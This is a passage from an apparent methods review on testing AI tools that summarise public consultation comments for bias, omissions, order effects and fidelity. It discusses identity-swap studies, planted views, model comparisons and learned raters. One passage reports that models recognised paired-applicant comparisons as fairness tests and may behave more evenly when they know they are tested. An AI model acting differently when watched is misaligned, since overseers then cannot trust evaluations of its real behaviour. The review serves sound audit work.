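Here $k_t$ is the number of original points still intact in text $t$, assuming that no lost point returns. If that number falls from 40 to 30, then 29, then 28 and finally 14, the four steps keep 75%, 97%, 97% and 50% of the points they receive. The first and last steps account for 24 of the 26 lost points, which an average loss per step would hide.

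The tester can then restore a lost point and rerun the later steps. If the point disappears again, those steps need fixing too. Asking the final step to write more fully is no substitute for these fixes. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for a version for human readers, the number of surviving details in the library article rose only from 8.7 to 8.8.

Attaching comment numbers to every point makes the tracing faster, but someone should check a sample of the numbers against the comments. Ou and Lapata had models cite their sources during merging and found that the models struggled to cite accurately.

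## Experiments that vary the input or the model

Suppose a summary of the ten bus-lane comments leaves out the wheelchair user's comment. The AI intermediary may treat disabled people's comments differently, favour comments that come first, or drop any view that only one person holds. It may also drop a different comment each time it runs. A single summary can't distinguish these explanations, so a tester changes one thing in the input, keeps the rest the same, and compares many summaries of each version. If the wheelchair user's comment appears in 95% of summaries when it comes first and in 60% when it comes ninth, position is one cause of the omission.

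### Chance variation and the number of trials

The tester also has to know how much the summaries vary when the input and the model stay the same. Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, tested how models summarise comments on US federal rules. In a pilot, they sent each prompt five times at temperature zero, the least random setting. Depending on the model, 0% to 44% of prompts produced identical text all five times.

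Suppose an AI intermediary omits a comment 10% of the time, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 15% after a change in the input. The usual approximation for the number of trials in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two omission rates, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real).

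$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.09 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 682$$

The test therefore needs about 680 trials per condition. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take only about 200. A test with 20 runs can detect only very large effects.

To draw conclusions about comments in general, the tester should use many different comments. Running 136 comments five times each gives 680 summaries, but runs on the same comment tend to agree. If they correlate at $\rho$, then $m$ runs give only as much information as $m/(1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. In Kim and colleagues' main study, adding an identity changed a summary's similarity score by amounts that correlated at 0.88 between runs. If omissions were equally repeatable, the 680 summaries would give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

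Using the same comments in both conditions reduces the number needed. If 6% of comments disappear only after the change and 1% only before it, McNemar's test needs about 220 comments, each summarised both ways.

### Swapping the author

An identity swap tests whether the apparent author affects how the AI intermediary treats a comment. The tester removes anything that reveals the real author, adds an invented name or job, and has the model summarise the comment. The tester then changes only the name or job and has the model summarise it again.

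Kim and colleagues attached different author identities to 182 comments on two environmental rules and had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta summarize them. They chose 16 names to suggest White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women, and presented each name as both a financial analyst and a street vendor, which gave 32 identities. They also tested versions with no author and versions with added spelling and grammar errors. In total, the models wrote over 106,000 summaries.

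Only the job had a consistent effect, and it was small. Cosine similarity between summary and comment averaged 0.77, and it was about 0.010 lower for the street vendor than for the financial analyst. This drop appeared in all eight models and ranged from roughly 0.9% for Google's to 1.3% for Anthropic's. Summaries for the street vendor were also simpler by 0.7 school grades. Adding about two errors per 100 words made almost no difference.

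The job title itself may account for part of this effect. The grade-level formula includes 11.8 times the average number of syllables per word, and "financial analyst" has three more syllables than "street vendor". Mentioning the job once in a 100-word summary would create a gap of 0.35 grades, half of the reported difference. "Street vendor" may also move a summary's embedding further from a comment about emissions than "financial analyst" does. The study's definitions of its measures don't exclude the job title, so a useful follow-up would delete it from the summaries before scoring them.

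The extreme cases are more worrying than the averages. One model summarised a comment in detail when it had no author, but when the same comment was attributed to a street vendor, the model wrote only "No further substantive feedback was provided." Counting such dismissals for both jobs would show whether this is a pattern or an occasional failure.

The findings on race are less conclusive than the headline suggests. Asian men's names lowered similarity by an estimated 0.016 compared with White men's names, a larger drop than the job effect. But each group had only two names, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.034 to a rise of 0.003. Even within the same group, summaries changed much more for "Thuy Kim" than for "Hung Nguyen", so a study that used only one of these names could have reached a different conclusion. Kim and colleagues found no effect of gender.

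*When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, makes much stronger claims. The design calls for models to summarise 10,000 federal comments, first without details about the author and then with an invented age, gender, education, politics and location. In what the abstract calls initial testing, the summaries used gendered wording such as "She urges" only for women and weakened some criticism. The models averaged below 0.5 on a "Democratic Representation Index", where 1 means that demographics make no difference.

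The abstract doesn't report how many of the 10,000 comments the researchers had tested, how they calculate the index, how the models compared, or how uncertain the average is. The work therefore provides a full design and some early findings, and the index may rest on fewer than the planned 10,000 comments. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that the average effects are small, although their measures would barely register a phrase like "She urges".

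Comparing groups without a swap provides weaker evidence. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychology researchers judged whether summaries of life interviews used stereotypes about the person's race or gender, and whether the person came across as competent. These judgments can identify offensive or inaccurate summaries. But if one group seems less competent on average, that may partly reflect differences in the interviews themselves.

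Another weakness of swap tests is that a model may recognise them and behave more evenly than usual. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), models compared applicants who were identical apart from one detail. They described the comparison as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, even when the detail was something like a hobby. When the researchers camouflaged the comparison, the models gave this description unprompted only 2% of the time. Summarising one comment at a time should make the test harder to recognise, because the model never sees two versions side by side.

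The format of the answer can also affect the result. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) discusses four audits of models that make decisions. In one, swapping pronouns changed 1% to 18% of verdicts about occupations. Another found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, and traced this to a bias towards whichever option came first and a "don't know" option that was chosen often. Testers should therefore randomise the order of the options even when they are studying identity.

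### Changing the order

To test whether order affects the summary, the tester changes only the sequence of the comments. With ten bus-lane comments, ten rotations put every comment in every position once. With thousands, the tester shuffles them many times and checks whether a comment appears in the summary more often when it is near the start.

Unless researchers shuffle the text, it is hard to tell whether a summary includes a point because of its position or its content. Alessa and colleagues found that summaries of reviews and interviews were slightly closer to the beginning of the text (0.83 to 0.86) than to the end (0.82 to 0.84). But people often state their main point first, so a good summary could also be closer to the beginning.

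Studies that changed the order of the inputs disagree about its effect. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) gave a model 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, in all six possible orders. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (Olabisi and Agrawal, 2024) used 25 sets of 90 tweets in three dialects of English, and either shuffled the tweets or grouped them by dialect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reordered much larger sets of opinions.

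| Study | Input | Measure | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma | 3 articles | BERTScore | First article favoured |
| Ma | 3 articles | ROUGE-L and SummaC | None significant |
| Olabisi and Agrawal | 90 tweets in blocks | Cosine similarity to each dialect's tweets | First dialect usually favoured |
| Olabisi and Agrawal | 90 tweets, shuffled | Cosine similarity to each dialect's tweets | Little or none |
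| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | 500 and 1,000 opinions | Scores from a trained judge | None meaningful |

The way views are spread through the input probably explains much of the disagreement. In a set of three articles, each article presents one side, so a model that favours the start of the input favours whichever side comes first. The same applies to a debate, which may be why summaries of European Parliament debates underrepresented the middle speakers. In a shuffled set of 1,000 opinions, a common point appears throughout, so a model can overlook a long stretch of the input and still report it. If the model overlooks the only place where a view appears, it will miss that view.

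The result also depends on the measure. Moving an article to first place raised its BERTScore by 0.02 to 0.04, but Ma found no significant change in shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) or in entailment (SummaC). These null results are weak evidence that order has no effect on those two measures, because the analysis treated the summaries as unrelated instead of comparing each article with itself in different positions. Averaging can also hide an order effect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* averages the judge's scores over all the opinions, so the average could stay the same if early contributors gained as much as later ones lost.

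Models also differ in how the order of the input affects them. Olabisi and Agrawal measured the gap in similarity between the dialects that a summary resembled most and least. For BART, an older and smaller model, the gap was 0.23 when tweets in White-aligned English came first and 0.01 when the tweets were shuffled. For Claude 3 Opus, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.06 in every arrangement. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews other work in which some models favoured the start of the input and others the end.

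*Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that models neglect the middle of an input mainly when the input fills less than half of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. As the input nears that limit, models favor the start less and stop neglecting the middle. This may explain why some tests with very long inputs found no such neglect. Ma's articles, at most about 4,800 words per set, filled only a tiny part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's window.

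Summaries written by people are a useful baseline. Olabisi and Agrawal found that people's summaries did not noticeably favor early or late tweets. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), all the untrained models tended to miss evidence from the middle of long documents. The reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document in all but one dataset. Training on shuffled documents reduced the models' bias but made their citations worse.

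Shuffling the comments before summarising them is an easy precaution for a consultation team. Comments sorted by date can form blocks much like the blocks of dialect in Olabisi and Agrawal's test, for instance when a campaign's letters all arrive on the same day.

### Planting a view

A tester who adds a view to the comments knows how many people hold it and where it appears. *Summary of a Haystack* (2024) tests long-document summaries this way. The researchers generate documents that contain known insights, ask a model for a 200- to 300-word answer, and score whether the answer includes each insight and cites the right documents.

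A planted view can test attribution as well as coverage. In one example, five documents recommend a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study. An answer covered this advice fully, but only 50% of its citations for it were correct, and they included only 20% of the right documents. It could have received those scores by citing one of the five documents and one wrong document.

For the bus lane, the tester could start with 200 real comments, none of which mentions the mobile library. The tester writes 40 differently worded comments saying that the lane would block the library's stop, and replaces 2, 10 or 40 of the real comments with them. The AI intermediary then summarises each version 50 times, with the comments in a new random order each time. Invented results might look like this:

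| Planted comments out of 200 | Summaries that mention the library | Usual description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | |
| 2 (1%) | 12% | "One resident" |
| 10 (5%) | 64% | "Some residents" |
| 40 (20%) | 100% | "Many residents" |

The table shows roughly how common a view must be before the AI intermediary reports it reliably. With 50 summaries, the 64% figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The version with no planted comments checks for additions, since any mention of the library there would be invented. The descriptions can show whether a view was given the wrong weight, for instance if two comments became "many residents".

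Planted comments should resemble the real ones in length and tone. If they are all tidy and the real ones are not, the model may treat them differently because of their style. The tester can also plant the same view in angry and formal versions to see whether style affects how likely the model is to pass it on.

### Mirroring the comments

A mirrored test reverses every opinion, turning supporters into opponents and vice versa. It can show whether the political leanings in models' own policy comments also affect their summaries.

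Suppose 60 of 100 commenters support the lane and 40 oppose it. In the mirrored version, 40 support it and 60 oppose it. The tester measures the share of each summary that goes to supporters, averaged over many runs:

| AI intermediary | Original | Mirrored | Slant | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and proportional | 60% | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Slanted towards supporters | 70% | 50% | +10 points | 1 |
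| Exaggerates any majority | 70% | 30% | 0 | 2 |
| Always gives equal space | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns come from

$$\text{slant} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 - 1}{2} \qquad \text{response} = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{q_1 - q_2}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the supporters' shares of the original and mirrored summaries, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the corresponding shares of commenters who are supporters. With only the original comments, the tester couldn't distinguish the slanted intermediary from the one that exaggerates majorities, because both give supporters 70%. In the mirrored version, the slanted one still favours supporters, while the other favours the new majority. Whether equal space is a fault depends on the tester's standard of fair weight.

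Writing the mirrored comments is the hard part. "I am against it. My customers park where the lane would go" could become "I am for it. My customers arrive by bus." But the wheelchair user's need for the parking bay has no natural opposite, and an intermediary may justifiably give less space to a weak or implausible reason. People who don't know which version is the original should therefore rate how convincing the comments in each pair are.

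The tester can avoid inventing reasons by reversing the proposal instead. If the city plans to remove an existing bus lane, the nurse who relies on the bus now opposes the plan, for the same reason as before. This tests whether the AI intermediary favours the government's proposal, but not whether it favours buses.

### Comparing models on the same comments

A tester can also keep the comments the same and change the model. Fan and Yao used GPT-5 to match comments with parts of EPA rules, and they acknowledge that they didn't repeat the matching with a different kind of model.

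*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium on 1,260 comments about a rule setting which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. Each model labelled every comment as supporting or opposing the rule and named the comment's main argument in one or two words. The researchers tried five wordings of the prompt and ran each once per model.

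They then gave the models a list of 17 arguments that nutrition researchers had developed from 303 of the same comments. Each model sorted all the comments into these categories ten times. Najera and colleagues checked the results against 150 comments that they had labelled themselves.

| Model | Stance accuracy, open prompts | Average number of themes | Theme accuracy with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
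| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 232 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 237 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 162 | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 137 | 41% |

The models were about equally good at telling support from opposition. The best model classified only about four more of the 150 comments correctly than the worst. But a team that chose a model for its stance accuracy would have picked Mistral Medium, which was the worst at identifying arguments when it had to use the experts' list.

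The number of themes overstates how finely the models divided the comments, because they used many labels only once or twice. Najera and colleagues also calculated Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of comments with theme $i$. It averaged 6.00 bits for Gemini and 5.16 for Mistral. Since $2^H$ is the number of equally common themes that would give the same entropy, these figures correspond to about 64 and 36 themes. The difference is still large enough to change what an official reads.

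The researchers compared the effects of the model and the prompt using Jaccard similarity, the number of labels that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. Similarity averaged 0.13 for the same model with different prompts and 0.03 for different models, so changing the model changed the labels more than rewording the prompt did. Because each prompt ran only once, the 0.13 also includes chance variation, so the comparison slightly overstates the effect of rewording.

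But both figures are misleadingly low, because the calculation uses raw label strings, so "Reduced food access" and "Reduces food access" count as different themes. In a later part of the study, software reduced 150 different labels to 52 groups by merging those with similar embeddings, and the researchers then reduced these to 34 by hand. That part covered only 40 comments, so it can't show how much of the disagreement over all 1,260 was due to wording.

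The experts' list gives stronger evidence because every model had to choose from the same labels, and the models still disagreed about the main argument of most comments.

### Using disagreement to direct human review

Najera and colleagues give each model one vote per comment, based on the theme it chose most often, and place the comment in one of four classes:

| Class | How the models voted | Open prompts | With the experts' list |
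|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Binary theme split | They chose two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Deep theme disagreement | They chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Stance disagreement | They differed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The classes are meant to show reviewers which comments need a person's attention. Reviewers could start with stance disagreements, because these affect the count of supporters. A comment with deep disagreement may make several arguments, so a reviewer should read it in full and could record more than one theme. For a binary split, the reviewer can compare the two themes and keep both if both fit.

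The stance and deep disagreements add up to 266 comments (21% of the total) with the experts' list and 1,067 with open prompts. A small team could read 266 comments, but with open prompts the classes would save the team very little work.

Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppresses deep disagreement without resolving it. This is partly right, since a model that must choose one of 17 categories can't report an argument that none of them covers. But the open prompts also exaggerated the disagreement. In one of the study's examples of deep disagreement, the labels included "Reduced Access", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access", and all four models agreed that the commenter opposed the rule. The list's categories also overlap, with separate ones for nutrition, health and the relationship between them, so some of the binary splits may reflect little real disagreement.

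About 475 of the 1,260 comments were near-copies of nine form-letter templates, so one disagreement about a popular template could count dozens of times in the percentages. A team could classify each template once and report the number of copies separately.

### What a human reader added

For a closer comparison, Najera and colleagues chose 40 comments, ten from each class. The four models and one human annotator labelled them independently. Each model then received the other models' labels and could revise its own. The annotator saw the models' labels from both rounds before revising.

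| Labeller | Kept the same framing | Adopted another labeller's | Introduced a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 5 | 12 |
| Human annotator | 19 | 12 | 9 |

The annotator changed more labels than any model did, and nine of the 21 changes introduced a new framing. One commenter supported the rule because many families can't afford healthy food. The models labelled this as healthy food access, nutrition access or reducing food insecurity. The annotator first wrote that the proposal would improve the health of less affluent people, then broadened this to the health of the population after seeing a passage a model had quoted.

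This is a good reason to have people read some of the comments, but it doesn't show that only people find new framings, since Llama introduced 12 and the annotator introduced nine. A framing counted as new if it was absent from the first round, so some of the annotator's nine could match labels from the models' second round.

The researchers asked the models for one or two words and the annotator for a phrase, which may also have contributed to the difference. A longer label can include a detail that puts it in a separate group, even if the reader understood the comment the same way. The grouping also depended on the researchers' choices. Before they merged groups by hand, Llama was counted as introducing new framings in 20 of the 40 comments, compared with 12 afterward.

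Because the study had only one annotator, we can't tell whether other people would notice the same things. Another reader might have agreed with the models more often, or found nine different framings. If several people labeled the same comments, we could see how much human readers disagree, which is the natural comparison for the disagreement between models.

### When the models share a bias

Four models can also agree on the same mistake. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and models in 195 New York Times debates. Of the people's main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Models from different companies repeatedly made the same points. The models were writing essays, not summarising comments, so the overlap in summaries may be smaller. But if summaries share the skew against labour unions that Spangher and colleagues found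 in models' own policy comments, all four models could miss a union's argument and the comment would still count as consensus.

Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the comments on which the models agree. In Najera and colleagues' study, the models agreed on 377 comments when they used the experts' list. If a reviewer checked 60 of these and found no errors, the error rate among the 377 would probably be below 5%.

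The mirrored test can also reveal a slant that all the models share, because it compares each model's summaries of the original comments with its summaries of the reversed ones. If four models all gave supporters 10 percentage points too much space, their summaries would match in this respect, but the test would show a slant of +10 for each model.

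## Ratings by people and the automatic judges trained on them

Most of the tests so far compare one text with another. A tester can also show people a summary and ask whether it represents them. People notice when a summary mentions the subject they raised but gets their opinion wrong, which embeddings often miss. But their ratings also tend to depend on whether they like the summary.

DeliberationBank, the dataset behind *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, contains thousands of such ratings. The researchers first collected 3,000 opinions by asking ten questions, each answered by 300 Americans. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B then summarised these opinions in sets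 of ten or more. Each model summarised each set three times, which gave 750 summaries across the five models.

A new group of 4,500 people rated the summaries, with six people for each one. Each rater first wrote their own opinion on the question, then scored the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- Representativeness is how far the summary reflects the rater's own perspective.
- Informativeness is how much useful information it gives.
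- Neutrality is how balanced and unbiased it is.
- Policy approval is whether the rater would want policymakers to use it.

The raters also compared their summary with a second one on the same question.

### A small model trained to predict the ratings

Consultation teams can't recruit six raters for every draft, so the researchers looked for an automatic substitute. They gave general-purpose language models the same instructions, question, opinion and summaries that each rater had seen. The correlation between the models' scores and people's was no higher than 0.4 on any dimension.

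The researchers then trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge, from DeBERTa, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it. It reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts that person's four scores. The researchers trained it on 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings and tested it on the other 900. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48 on average, compared with about 0.20 for the next-best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also took 0.03 seconds per opinion, while most of the language models took more than eight, so it could check a summary against 1,000 opinions one at a time in half a minute instead of over two hours.

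The advantage is smaller on representativeness, which matters most for testing an AI intermediary, and when the language models see a few rated examples first. These are the rank correlations with people's ratings:

| Judge | Questions | Represent­ativeness | Inform­ativeness | Neutrality | Policy approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeliberationJudge | Original ten | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
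| GPT-5 with five examples | Original ten | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with five examples | Original ten | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| DeliberationJudge | Two new ones | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The last row is the most relevant to a consultation, which nearly always asks a new question. DeliberationJudge did much worse on the two new questions, which were about banning phones in schools and about flexible work. The researchers don't report how GPT-5 did on them, but it might well have beaten DeliberationJudge, since it had less training on the original ten questions to rely on.

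The way the researchers divided the data may explain part of the drop. They assigned sets of ratings to training or testing at random, and each summary had six raters, so nearly every summary in the test had also appeared in training with other people's scores. DeliberationJudge could do fairly well by learning which summaries and topics people liked, without learning much about whether a summary represents a particular opinion. Putting all of a summary's ratings in either training or testing would have made the test harder and more useful.

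A correlation of 0.48 is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows the highest correlation a judge could reach. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, and someone else with the same opinion might have given a different score. If two such people's ratings correlated at 0.5, even a perfect judge's scores could correlate with a single person's ratings at no more than $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. A second person's rating for a few hundred of the combinations would have made it possible to estimate the actual maximum.

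### Ranking models

Random errors in individual ratings matter less when a tester only wants to know which model writes the best summaries, because averaging removes many of the errors. DeliberationJudge ranked the five models in the same order as people did for informativeness (a rank correlation of 1.00) and in nearly the same order for neutrality and policy approval (both 0.90). The correlation for representativeness was 0.60, which a random order of five models would reach or exceed about 18% of the time.

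The researchers used DeliberationJudge to rank 18 models. GPT-5 Mini came first with an average score of 0.622, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B came last with 0.550. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were all within 0.01 of GPT-5 Mini. These differences are too small for a consultation team to use in choosing between the four, because the published margins of error cover variation in the scores but not mistakes by the judge. All these models are also more than a year old.

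### Two definitions of a minority

To see how well models represent minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways.

Under the first definition, the minority was everyone who said they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. DeliberationJudge's representativeness scores for this group were lower by up to 0.08 on tariffs and by about 0.02 on AI.

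The second definition was statistical. The researchers computed an embedding for each opinion and looked for opinions in sparse areas, using a measure called the local outlier factor:

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{y \in N(x)} \frac{d(y)}{d(x)}$$

Here $N(x)$ is the set of the $k$ opinions closest to opinion $x$ (20 in this study), and $d$ is how densely other opinions surround a given one. If the opinions around an opinion's neighbours are twice as dense as those around the opinion itself, its factor is 2. The researchers divided the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions by topic, and took roughly the most unusual tenth of each group as outliers. The average gap for these outliers was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten original questions, it averaged 0.036 and varied little between models.

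Random groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gaps are not due to chance. The researchers report that the gap for outliers across the ten questions was 34 times the random one. That ratio is a poor measure of how serious the problem is, because random differences shrink as a study gets larger. With enough opinions, even a trivial gap would be hundreds of times the random one.

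The two definitions mostly identified different people. The number of people who met both, divided by the number who met either, was 9.0% on tariffs and 9.6% on AI. The published figures imply that about 18 of the 1,000 people in the tariff group met both definitions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Whether people felt they were in the minority was therefore almost unrelated to whether they wrote something unusual. One self-described minority member wrote that they weren't sure about the tariffs and that more data was needed, a view many others shared. One outlier wrote that AI helped them ferment kombucha, but didn't consider this a minority view.

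By a minority, an official would probably mean a small group of people who take the same side, and neither definition fits that. Because the researchers looked for outliers separately among supporters, opponents and neutral respondents on tariffs, they found people with unusual reasons rather than a rare position. If only 8% of respondents had supported the tariffs, all for ordinary reasons, few of them would have counted as outliers. A tester who cares about such a group should compare scores by stance directly.

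### How much a gap of 0.08 matters

DeliberationJudge's scores look smaller than they are because of how the researchers rescaled the ratings. To fit comparisons and ratings on one scale, they converted a rating $r$ to

$$y = \frac{r + 1}{8}$$

A rating of 1 therefore becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75. A gap of 0.08 equals 0.64 points on the original five-point scale, and gaps of 0.03 to 0.04 are about a quarter to a third of a point.

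An average gap of 0.64 points could mean that the summary was slightly worse for everyone in the minority, which few of them would notice. It could also mean that the summary left out about a fifth of them, who would have rated it 1 instead of 4, and served the rest as well as anyone else. These problems are very different but can produce the same average, so a consultation team should count the people who gave very low ratings and read what they wrote.

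The gaps are also about as large as the differences between models. The best and worst of the 18 models were 0.072 apart on the overall score, less than the largest gap on tariffs, so switching to a better model is unlikely to close the gaps.

All these minority figures are predictions by DeliberationJudge, because nobody in the minority groups rated the summaries. The true gaps could be larger, since a judge trained on inconsistent ratings tends to keep its predictions close to the average. They could also be smaller if DeliberationJudge gives low scores to hesitant or unusual wording regardless of the summary, which is plausible because the researchers found that self-described minorities often sounded unsure. Asking a few hundred of these contributors to rate the summaries would check the predictions.

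### What a low rating means

The people who rated the 750 summaries had not written any of the opinions that the models summarised. A low score for representativeness could mean that the model left out the rater's view or that nobody in the input held it. A view that 5% of people hold will be missing from about 60% of random sets of ten opinions ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), and even a faithful summary of those sets would disappoint the people who hold it. With 300 opinions, the problem nearly disappears for a view that common but remains for rarer ones.

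DeliberationJudge may have learned to reward summaries that mention many different views, because those suited raters whose opinions were not in the input. When the researchers used it to compare models, it scored each summary against opinions that had been in the input. The average score rose as the input grew from ten opinions to about 100, then levelled off. The rise is odd, because ten people should be easier to represent than 100. The researchers take it as a sign that models benefit from moderately large inputs, but a learned preference for summaries that mention many views could also explain it.

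The raters didn't read the original opinions, so they couldn't detect an invented reason, a wrong count or a view credited to the wrong group. A smooth summary that added several things people hadn't said could score well on all four dimensions. Policy approval is an especially poor measure of fidelity, because someone who supports tariffs might not want policymakers to read an accurate report that most people oppose tariffs.

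Asking the contributors to rate the output solves some of these problems, because their opinions were certainly in the input and they know what they said. They can also point out what the output gets wrong.

### How the Habermas Machine uses critiques

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built correction by participants into the process. Their system, the Habermas Machine from Google DeepMind, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through reasoned discussion. It writes a statement on behalf of a small group whose members disagree. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the steps:

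1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model, called the reward model, predicts how each person would rank them, and a simulated election picks a winner. The system repeats this to get several candidates.
3. The participants rank the candidates, and the winner becomes the group's first statement.
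4. Each participant writes a critique of it. The system uses the critiques, the opinions and the first statement to produce revised candidates in the same way.
5. The participants rank the revised candidates, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

A round on one question takes about 15 minutes. Participants never talk to each other directly.

The reward model does a similar job to DeliberationJudge. It too is a fairly small model that did better than a much larger general-purpose one because the researchers had trained it on people's choices. The simulated election contributed more to the popularity of the final statements than any other part of the system.

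The research had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) gives it as just over 56%, where 50% would mean no preference. The mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine beats a trained facilitator.

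Participants preferred the revised statements to the first ones, and this held after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort people had put in. Groups also ended up less divided. At a talk reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler said opinions changed only a little, and hardly at all on deeply entrenched issues.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population and got similar results. This supports the findings, although the same team ran both studies with the same system. Replications by other groups would be more convincing, particularly in other countries and on questions where the result affects a real decision.

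### Measuring the minority's weight

To see how much the minority influenced the result, the researchers embedded every opinion and every winning statement. They then used a regression to estimate which mixture of the opinions came closest to the statement. In simplified form,

$$g \approx w_{\text{maj}}\,\bar{e}_{\text{maj}} + w_{\text{min}}\,\bar{e}_{\text{min}}$$

Here $g$ is the embedding of the group statement, $\bar{e}_{\text{maj}}$ and $\bar{e}_{\text{min}}$ are the average embeddings of the majority's and minority's opinions, and the two weights add up to 1. The researchers assigned people to the majority or minority by whether they initially agreed with the proposal. If one of five people opposed a lower voting age, a proportional weight for that person would be 0.2. A weight of 0.3 would mean that the statement was closer to the dissenter's opinion than proportional weighting would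 put it.

The first statements gave minorities weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave them more. People who dislike a statement probably ask for more in their critiques than people who like it, which could explain the change. In a consultation, corrections can bring back a missing view, but they can also make it look more common than it is, so a tester should measure weight again after each round.

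Like other embedding measures, this one can mistake a shared subject for a shared opinion. It is also limited because, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper, a good compromise often contains ideas that are not a mixture of the original opinions. In one published session about compulsory voting, the winning statement proposed that the government invest in other ways to raise turnout, which none of the five participants had suggested. The proposal was a sensible attempt to find agreement, but as a report of what the participants said, the statement included an added opinion.

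The researchers also tested for bias by checking whether statements that leaned to one side pushed people's opinions in that direction, and found no statistical relationship. In surveys, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure and usually felt they had influenced the outcome. These results are reassuring about manipulation in the experiment, but they don't measure whether a statement leaves out or softens someone's view.

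### Does the search for agreement hide disagreement?

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the system optimises language for agreement and may produce only an "illusion of consensus". He points out that the study didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other. He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think a machine is neutral. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design overemphasises agreement and reduces participation to writing and rating opinions in private. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

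Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, similarly criticizes Polis and its experiments with language models because generic statements can be widely acceptable and give an appearance of agreement while the real conflict continues. A Dutch civic association stopped using Polis after one trial because it saw no connection between the statements the software had identified as consensus.

In a consultation, the main risk is that the official reads only the final statement. If four people want a lower voting age and the fifth opposes it but accepts a vague sentence about "encouraging young people to take part", all five may like the statement. But the official won't learn that they disagreed about the voting age, or who was on which side.

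Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, identify a problem with how the Habermas Machine picks the winning statement. It uses the Schulze method, so if one statement beats every other in head-to-head votes, that statement always wins. A slight majority can therefore outvote a minority that finds the statement unacceptable. The finding that minorities had a fair weight holds only on average, so it doesn't guarantee fair weight to any particular group.

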